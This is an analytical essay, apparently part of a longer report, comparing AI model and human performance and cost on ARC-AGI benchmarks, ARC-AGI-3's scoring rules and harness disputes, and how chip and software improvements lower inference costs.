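| March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26.80 | $4,560 |

This explains most of the disagreement between published figures for the same computation. ARC Prize now lists the smaller run at $26 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues gave $200 and $20,000 for the two runs, and Tom's Guide reported that the estimate for the larger run had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000.

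ARC Prize estimated that it could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle. It later listed $17 per task for its human panels, because it had paid participants mainly for turning up, but still thought $2–5 was achievable (ARC Prize, 2025). At the December 2025 price, the smaller run cost about five times as much per puzzle as paying a person $5, and the larger run cost about 900 times as much. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100 for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle.

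At equal cost, people were almost certainly ahead of the larger run. For $4,560 per puzzle, ARC Prize could have hired hundreds of people and combined their answers. In the crowd-worker study described earlier, about ten people tried each puzzle in a similar set, and at least one of them solved it in 98.8% of cases. We don't know whether people or the model would be ahead at $5 per puzzle, which would have bought one o3-preview attempt at the December 2025 price, because ARC Prize published results only for six attempts and for 1,024.

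OpenAI never released this model to users, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, below the crowd workers' average of 64.2%. At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because those puzzles were probably the easier ones.

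OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released version had less test-time compute and was tuned for chat and other products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that it was also a smaller model. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released model directly on them. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from the smaller compute budget. A year later, *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* noted that newer models had made scores like the preview's far cheaper to achieve.

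### What each unit hides

Dollars are the most practical unit for many comparisons because they can cover tokens, experiments and wages together. But a model's list price may be well above or below what it costs the company to produce the answer. Wages also vary between countries and professions, so a model may be cheaper than an expert in San Francisco but more expensive than an equally good one in Nairobi.

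Most dollar figures leave out the cost of training models and educating people. A company spreads the cost of training a model over all its users, and a person uses their education throughout a career, so it isn't obvious how much of either to count towards one test. The omission can still matter. One NanoGPT contributor told METR that his first record took about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the system, while his latest took about 10 minutes. He had also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking about the project and discussing it with others. METR left this background work out of its estimate of human labour, which was about 1,650 hours across all contributors.

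METR's comparison also treated computing costs unevenly. It counted the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but ignored the contributors' spending on computation because it was modest. METR admits that its agents probably ran experiments wastefully. Cheaper experiments would have made the agents look more efficient, although METR doubts that the crossing points would have changed much.

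Wall-clock time is the natural unit for anyone with a deadline, but it doesn't measure how much work ran in parallel, which saves time without saving money. o3-preview's larger run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one but took only about 11 times as long, 13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this ambiguity by giving each researcher one chip and allowing one experiment at a time. Their factor of 2.3 is therefore a saving of time on the same hardware, and doesn't show that the model could do the work in the same time with less than half the chips.

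Speed also depends on the company running the model and on the software around it. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. The best models now score well above the human reference of 72.4% on OSWorld. Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra's score but took 4.4 times as long per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best score in about the same time, and cost $0.11 per task compared with Astra's $0.71.

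ARC Prize allows people and models two answers per puzzle, but this rule doesn't limit how much work they do before answering. For example, o3-preview generated 1,024 candidate solutions before submitting its answers. A person may also test and reject several ideas mentally, and no one can count those.

Comparing energy use would avoid the problem of changing prices. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a typical 2.3-minute attempt in the ARC-AGI-2 study used less than one watt-hour. ARC Prize put a person's energy cost at "mere cents" per puzzle but gave no figure for o3-preview, and AI companies rarely publish how much energy their models use on a benchmark. Energy use also leaves out most of the cost of hardware. An H100 uses perhaps 10 or 20 cents of electricity in an hour, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn price that hour at $2.50.

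ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people by counting their actions, which leaves out the thinking between actions. On OSWorld, raising an older Gemini model's effort from low to medium cut its steps per task from 56 to about 33 but more than doubled the tokens it wrote.

### Whether cost matters to the word "superhuman"

ARC Prize argues that cost is part of what its benchmark is meant to measure. A program with unlimited time and resources could solve the puzzles by brute-force search, which the organization does not count as intelligence. ARC Prize now reports a cost with every score, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. On this view, no score shows superhuman reasoning if it cost $4,560 to solve a puzzle that a person would solve for $5.

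Cost matters to employers because they can hire a person instead of using an agent. If the cost of the best agents is rising faster than the length of the tasks they can do, as Ord argued, these agents are becoming less competitive with people even as they improve.

Cost matters much less when the question is what a model can do at all. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, related to a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to METR, OpenAI reported the model's chance of success at different levels of test-time compute. Anyone deciding whether to use the model for routine work would need those figures. But the disproof would be just as correct if it had cost a hundred times as much, and mathematicians had failed to find one in eighty years. Cost also matters less in assessing dangerous abilities when the attacker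 is well funded.

This argument still needs a limit on the budget, and a sensible one is what a person or organisation might actually spend. With no limit, a program that generated random text and passed it to a proof checker would eventually find every proof that exists, but nobody would call it a superhuman mathematician. o3-preview's larger run cost $456,000 for 100 puzzles, which is within the limit. It was also far from blind search, because the model made 1,024 attempts and even a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. Its score was good evidence that a machine could outperform the average crowd worker on these puzzles, although hiring people to solve them would have been cheaper.

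## ARC-AGI-3, where models passed the human baseline in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The human baseline is 100%.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Each game's controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), prints the prompt that models receive. Models learn from it that they are playing a game, that they should win, and how to reply. They have to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

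Later levels build on earlier ones. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes parts of a game called ls20. In level 2, the player has to rotate a symbol and carry it to a goal before running out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Level 3 adds an object that changes the symbol's colour. By level 5, the object that rotates the symbol is moving, so the player has to time the contact as well as plan a route. One AI agent assumed that it could reuse the refuelling stations. It carried on for 42 moves after its expectations first proved wrong, and ran out of energy at a station it had already used.

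The designers allow only knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They exclude letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it (about one time in 355 in the game ls20). The designers required that long runs of random play fail to beat the later levels.

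Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models and 55 fully private ones for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public set should help little with them.

### The scoring rule

For each level a model completes, the score is

min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model used. In the example that ARC Prize gives, the baseline is 10 actions. A model that also takes 10 earns 100%, one that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Without the square, a model that took twice as many actions as people would still get half marks, which ARC Prize considered too generous. The 1% case would not occur in an official test, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model at five times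 the baseline. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that fails only the last of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

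Published descriptions of the rule differ because ARC Prize changed it three weeks after launch. When the benchmark launched on 25 March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best of about ten people, and the score for a level was capped at 100%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed to the median player and the cap rose to 115% on 14 April. All the results from July onwards therefore use the newer rule. The formula in the technical paper squares the 1.15 cap, which would allow 132% for a level, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115%.

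ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains both changes. In at least one level, players could make an early choice that they had no way of knowing was wrong, and that made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. A baseline set by one of the best players therefore depended partly on luck. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

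Under the new cap, a model can make up for a slow level with fast ones. If it earns 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game, it has 11.5 of the 15 points and needs only 3.5 of the last 5, which it gets even if it takes about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level. A score of 100% therefore no longer strictly means matching or beating the median on every level, as ARC Prize describes it.

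### Who the baseline represents

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and paid them about $130, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

ARC Prize calculates each level's baseline only from the people who completed it. It ranks them by number of actions and takes the middle count, or the higher of the middle two if the number of people is even. The baseline therefore leaves out the many people who got stuck. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays (42%). In the nine-level game su15, three of 13 people finished, and the median player cleared three levels, which limits the score to 6/45, or 13%.

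ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game. Like the ARC-AGI-2 figure, it pools results across people. Exactly ten people played each of five public games, and the published results show how many levels each player cleared. Given those counts, their average score could not have exceeded about 67%, even if they had all been perfectly efficient. The 100% baseline therefore describes a hypothetical player who finishes every level at the typical pace of the people who cleared it.

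In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to produce the result. The contrast does exaggerate the gap, but even the average participant was far ahead of the models of March 2026. momom2 also objected that the score is close to a yes-or-no test of matching people and can't measure superhuman play. The score has not turned out to be close to yes-or-no, since models have scored 8%, 30%, 63% and 81%. But momom2 is right about superhuman play. If a model used half the baseline's actions on every level, the caps would reduce its raw score of 400% to 100%.

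### Thinking between moves

Only commands that change the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour or run a thousand lines of code before its next move without lowering its score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists this "zero-cost internal computation" among the properties of the scoring rule that shaped the design of Banwait's agent.

Zeng and colleagues use the same property. In their harness, the model writes a program that predicts the effect of each action. The harness checks the program by replaying every past move, then uses it to search for a sequence of actions that should win. It carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails. On the public games, this raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7%, in Anthropic's ordinary programming harness, to 99.2%. The model used 57% as many actions as the human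 baseline. When the researchers made a different model describe the rules in prose instead of code, its score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 58.8%.

People can also think between moves, but the participants had at most half an hour, and nobody can search through thousands of imagined moves in that time. The score measures how much a player learns from each action, which would matter for a robot that might break something or a scientist with expensive experiments. It is a poor measure of efficiency in time or computation.

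### From below 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the companies' models, at 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 finished five games that no model had finished before. The model translated some of the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without being prompted.

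GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
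|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Higher effort cost less, although it usually costs more. Every action requires another call to the model, so thinking more about each action can save money if the model then needs fewer actions. Suppose a level takes 100 actions at 10 cents each. If more thinking raises the price of an action to 15 cents but cuts the number to 36, the level costs $5.40 instead of $10. Astra's saving between medium and maximum effort in the standard harness was about the same.

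With the adapter, reasoning effort made little difference to the score. The 99.9% is the best of several similar results, and the ranking of the effort settings may be due to chance. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% even at a reasoning effort of "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. At that setting there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

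Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must come from runs with the adapter, since a model that beat the baseline that often would have scored higher than 62.7%. On average it used 51.7% fewer actions than people, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan.

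### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize had originally decided to keep results with special harnesses off its official leaderboard and to list them on a separate community leaderboard, generally without checking them. Its technical paper argues that a generally intelligent system should not need people to build software for each new kind of task. It supports this with a test of a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on three public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a different game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it. A hand-built harness can thus produce an excellent score on some games without making the model better at new ones.

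In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued for a different harness, on the grounds that commercial developers fit the harness to each model's features, whereas ARC Prize's is deliberately generic. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported that these two settings tripled Sol's score and put it ahead of Opus 5, while Sol's official score was 7.8%.

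ARC Prize, which François Chollet co-founded, replied that it excludes company-specific settings from its official scores to keep comparisons between models fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether the official test conditions had been equal in practice. ARC Prize may have run Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came from the interface.

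OpenAI has the better argument on whether its settings are legitimate, because they are general features that help with any long task. They contain no hints about the games, so the Duke result isn't evidence against them. The human participants also remembered why they had made their last move. When it comes to comparing companies, ARC Prize has the stronger case, since a score with each company's own adapter reflects both the model and its memory software. Since September, ARC Prize has published results with and without these adapters.

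Readers can still confuse scores from different harnesses. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. In the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still an eightfold increase in two months.

### The December results

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December, along with new scores for the companies' models. The table combines the figures in Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with those in ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't name the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the harness was presumably the adapter, since the model's standard score is 81.2%.

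| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic leads in one column and OpenAI in the other. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish the models, while the standard scores span more than 30 points. No model has reached the official baseline in the standard harness, but Fable 5.2's 81.2% is probably higher than an average participant would score, given how many people failed to finish even the easier public games.

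The competition allowed much less compute. Entrants had to run everything on one graphics chip within nine hours, without internet access. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% on hidden games. According to Banwait, the winner of the first mid-season prize had scored 1.21%. Tufa's score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's in the standard harness, but competitors could build their systems specifically for these games, and their systems played a different set of hidden games. No one won the track's $700,000 grand prize.

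On the older ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed the competition's 85% threshold. The best, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) adds that Chen came second on ARC-AGI-3, 1.40 points behind Tufa Labs.

### What the models surpassed

The technical paper defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human action efficiency, on average, on private games the system hasn't seen before. GPT-6.2 Astra, using the provider adapter, has done this on the 55 semi-private games. That is a substantial achievement for a general-purpose model, though training on similar games may have helped. Because of the caps, the score doesn't show whether the model would also beat the best first-time players.

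People remain much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, whose 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize's human participants tried about nine games per session on average, so each attempt cost roughly $15–20. If people finish the private games as often as the public ones, each game a person finishes costs around $40, which makes the model more than eight times as expensive.

Success at these games also doesn't guarantee success at similar ones. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, uses text games with hidden rules. Zeng and colleagues report that the strongest model they originally tested won 71.4% of the games overall and 40% of those in the two hardest tiers, although at least one person had solved every game on a first attempt. GPT-6 Astra later won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with a basic harness, and all 21 with the program-writing harness.

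ARC Prize cautions that ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test in closed environments and that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that players can solve only by coming up with new ideas.

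## What cheaper, faster chips and more efficient software change

GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than paying people to play, but the cost of reaching a given score usually falls quickly after a model first reaches it. Better chips account for part of the fall and better software for more of it. The number of tokens that a sum of money buys depends on both:

tokens = dollars × computation per dollar × share of the chip used ÷ computation per token

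Computation per dollar is the chip's price-performance, the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar buys if the chip runs at full speed. Software never keeps a chip fully busy, so the share used is less than one. Computation per token depends mainly on the size of the model. A language model needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter, meaning each parameter that takes part in producing that token. (Looking back over earlier tokens takes further work, which becomes substantial in long responses.)

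A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose a chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and the software uses 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A million tokens need 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which take this chip 500 seconds. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the million tokens cost about $0.42.

Halving the rent, using 80% of the chip, or using a model with half as many active parameters would each halve that price, so a bill in dollars doesn't show whether a saving came from hardware or software.

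Real prices are higher. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 13 billion active parameters, so a million tokens would cost about 5 cents by this calculation. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists $0.28 per million output tokens, five times as much. Some of the difference presumably pays for overheads and profit. The calculation also assumes that the chip always gets data fast enough to keep calculating, which is hard to arrange while a model is writing a response.

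### Why speed is a separate matter

Each time a chip produces a token, it has to read the model's active parameters from memory. At one byte each, 100 billion parameters take up 100 GB. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second takes 12.5 milliseconds to read them, so it can generate at most 80 tokens a second for a single response, and a million-token chain of reasoning takes about 3.5 hours. The arithmetic for each token takes only half a millisecond, so a user who rented the chip for this one response would leave its processors idle 96% of the time. The million tokens would cost about $10.40, instead of the $0.42 they would cost if the processors were always busy.

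Operators avoid this waste by batching, so that each time the chip reads the parameters, it produces one token for each of many responses. With 25 responses in the batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The chip then produces 2,000 tokens a second in total, and the price falls to $0.42 per million tokens, but each response still grows by only 80 tokens a second. If the operator adds another 25 responses, the total stays at 2,000 tokens a second and each response slows to 40.

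Batching makes parallel attempts much faster than one long chain with the same total number of tokens. Twenty-five attempts in one batch can finish in the time of a single attempt, while the long chain takes 25 times as long.

Long responses are also harder to batch because the chip must store a separate record of each response's earlier tokens. Suppose the chip has 190 GB of memory, the model's parameters take up 100 GB, and each response has reached 100,000 tokens and needs 10 GB for its record. Only nine responses fit. The chip must also read all nine records at every step, so it produces about 380 tokens a second in total, and the price rises to about $2.20 per million tokens. A long chain of reasoning can therefore cost more per token than a short one, even on the same model and chip.

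Prompts are easier to process than responses because the chip has all of a prompt's tokens from the start and can work on many of them each time it reads the parameters. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2026), who describe a simulator for the systems that run language models in *Frontier*, note that arithmetic is the bottleneck for prompts and memory for responses, and that some operators now use separate groups of chips for the two jobs. The difference between prompts and responses probably helps explain why DeepSeek V4 Flash's input tokens cost half as much as its output tokens.

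The software that schedules this work strongly affects how much of the chip is used. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can prepare its instructions in advance for certain batch sizes. A batch of 33 responses then runs as a batch of 64 with 31 empty places. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the empty places added 23–46% to the work, but preparing the instructions in advance still cut the time per token by 32–47%. Citing earlier studies, they estimate that most teams never tune such settings systematically and so get only a third to a fifth of the output they could.

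Operators can speed up a single response by splitting each layer of the model across chips. If eight chips each hold an eighth of every layer, they can read their shares at the same time, which raises the limit from 80 to 640 tokens a second. The million-token chain could then finish in 26 minutes. The actual gain is smaller because the chips have to exchange results at each layer. Putting different layers on different chips makes room for a larger model, but it doesn't speed up a single response in the same way because every token still has to pass through the layers in order.

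Companies such as Groq and Cerebras have designed chips for speed that keep a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself. This memory is much faster than memory on separate chips, but it takes up a lot of silicon, so a large model needs either many chips or an enormous one.

Another method, speculative decoding, uses software to get several tokens from each reading of the parameters. *DeepSeek V4 Flash* comes with a small extra module that guesses the next few tokens, and the main model then checks them all at once, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains. Suppose the module guesses four tokens, and each guess has an 80% chance of being accepted if the ones before it were. The main model keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and supplies the next token itself. On average, one reading then yields

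1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

The speed limit rises from 80 to about 270 tokens a second, not counting the time spent guessing. The method takes more arithmetic because the model also checks guesses that it rejects, so it helps most when the batch is small and the processors would otherwise be idle.

### What a gain does to a score

Suppose each doubling of tokens adds 5 points to a model's score, which is close to the rate in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity example. If a dollar buys g times as many tokens, the score at a fixed budget rises by 5 × log₂(g) points. A tenfold fall in price adds about 17 points, and a 1.4-fold increase in tokens per dollar adds about 2.

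Cheaper, faster chips and more efficient software would not change a model's score at a fixed number of tokens, because the model would write the same text for less money. They also would not raise the score once it had reached a plateau.

The table covers four changes under the same assumption. Another assumption is that the operator can fill its batches, so arithmetic determines the price of each response and memory determines its speed.

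| Change | Points gained at fixed dollars | At fixed time, one response | At fixed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent falls to a tenth | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip does 1.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip reads memory twice as fast | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| New model needs half the tokens for any score | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Faster memory matters if a test has a time limit. In the three hours that students get for the AIME, a model generating 80 tokens a second could produce a response of 864,000 tokens. Doubling the speed would raise the score by 5 points if the model still benefited from longer reasoning, although the price per token might not change.

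The new model in the last row gains under every kind of budget because it has a different capability curve. Cheaper chips can have this effect indirectly, because they also lower the cost of training, so a company can train a better model for the same money.

### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36–66%), a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In an earlier study of graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI models run on, Epoch AI found a slower longer-term trend of about 32% a year, or a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

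If each doubling of tokens adds 5 points, a 49% annual improvement adds about 3 points a year at a fixed dollar budget. The actual gain could be larger or smaller because Epoch AI uses the top speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. It multiplies these speeds by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long gives the same result. The calculation also omits memory speed, which often determines how fast a model can generate text. MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, measures useful speed more closely because companies time complete systems on the same models under common rules, but it doesn't measure how much computation a dollar buys.

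Comparisons between manufacturers are less reliable than the overall trend. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI uses what Google pays to have its chips made, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit, so an outside customer renting the Google chip would get a smaller advantage.

Most people who run models rent chips or pay per token, and rents can rise even as chips improve. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to AI companies that had raised new money and to demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, which anyone can download and run. With the speeds assumed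 above, the higher rent raises the price of a million tokens from $0.24 to $0.33, which cancels almost a year of improvement at the average rate.

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that posted rental prices for the newest chips rose even more, from a median of $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The rise was probably due partly to a change in which chips providers offered, since the group includes Nvidia's B200 and B300, which were barely available to rent in 2024.

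### The falling price of a fixed score

The price of reaching a given score has fallen much faster than the price of computation. Epoch AI found that, on six benchmarks, the price per token of the cheapest model to reach a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For models matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year.

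Prices per token can exaggerate the saving, because a reasoning model may charge less per token but write many more of them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted the equation

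log(cost) = a + b × log(s / (1 − s)) + c × time

where s is the share of problems solved. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost for a constant score. By this method, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on a mock version of the AIME.

Gundlach and colleagues then separated the effects of hardware, software and competition. They repeated the calculation with only open models, which any company can offer to customers, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They divided the result by 1.43, their estimate of the yearly improvement in hardware, and attributed the rest to software. They attributed the difference between the results for open models and the full group to growing competition.

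| Yearly fall in cost at a constant score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| From hardware | 1.43-fold | 1.43-fold |
| From software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| From competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

These factors multiply, so their shares must be compared on a logarithmic scale. Hardware accounts for log(1.43)/log(5.3), or about 21%, of the fall in cost on GPQA Diamond and about 15% on the mock AIME. If all of the savings went into extra tokens, and each doubling of tokens still added 5 points, a fixed dollar budget would buy 12–18 more points each year, less than 3 of them from hardware.

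Changing the hardware estimate hardly affects this conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate from an Epoch AI analysis and assumed that costs fall by 30% a year, which means performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the title they cite for that analysis refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the software estimate for GPQA Diamond to 3.5-fold a year, and using Epoch AI's newer growth rate of 49% lowers it to 3.1-fold.

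The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model in their data, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have achieved. They suggest that many developers had goals other than a cheap benchmark score, such as fast responses. The cost also fell unevenly across GPQA Diamond scores, by 31-fold a year for the highest range and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, they had so few models that the data are compatible with no fall.

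Research on software progress in training gives some support to the threefold figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the figure with an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, halved about every nine months, which is a 2.5-fold improvement a year. But the paper also cites a much lower estimate, in which only a factor of 2.6 of the nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help at every scale. The rest came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If the same is true of answering questions, a small model may gain much less from new methods than a large one.

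Token prices fall more slowly when quality rises than when it is held fixed. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) grouped models by market tier and found that the price of a token halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. A buyer who moves to each new mid-range model gets better quality as well as a lower price, while a buyer who only wants last year's score can switch to a much cheaper model.

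Getting the best available score has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, while the rate of improvement on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified changed much less. The GPQA Diamond estimate comes from models on the frontier of cost and score. Controlling for cost made no difference among the seven record-holders alone, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of rising cost from the effect of time.

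### Where the software gains come from

Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 100 GB at 8 bits and 50 GB at 4 bits. Memory that reads 8 terabytes a second limits a single response to 40, 80 and 160 tokens a second, respectively. Using fewer bits also leaves more memory for batches. Rounding the parameters can make answers worse, so a quantised model may not quite match the original's score. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4-Flash 0731* lists the DeepSeek model in a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit formats.

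Developers can also reduce the number of parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). With this design, called a mixture of experts, the model does less than a twentieth of the arithmetic it would do if it used all 284 billion. The design saves less on memory, because the operator still has to store every parameter. Different tokens also use different parameters, so the chip has to read far more than 13 billion of them to process a large batch.

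In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's answers so that it learns to give similar answers with less computation. If a model with 10 billion parameters could match one with 100 billion on some benchmark, a million tokens would cost about 4 cents instead of 42. However, the small model may match the large one only on the kinds of problems it saw in training.

Better training can raise a model's score without changing the hardware or the cost of a token. The July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash has the same architecture, size and token price as the previous version, but its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index rose from 40 to 50.

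Newer models can also reach an answer with less reasoning. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort got the same score with 5 million, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data. If the newer model costs more per token, the total cost falls by a smaller proportion than the number of tokens.

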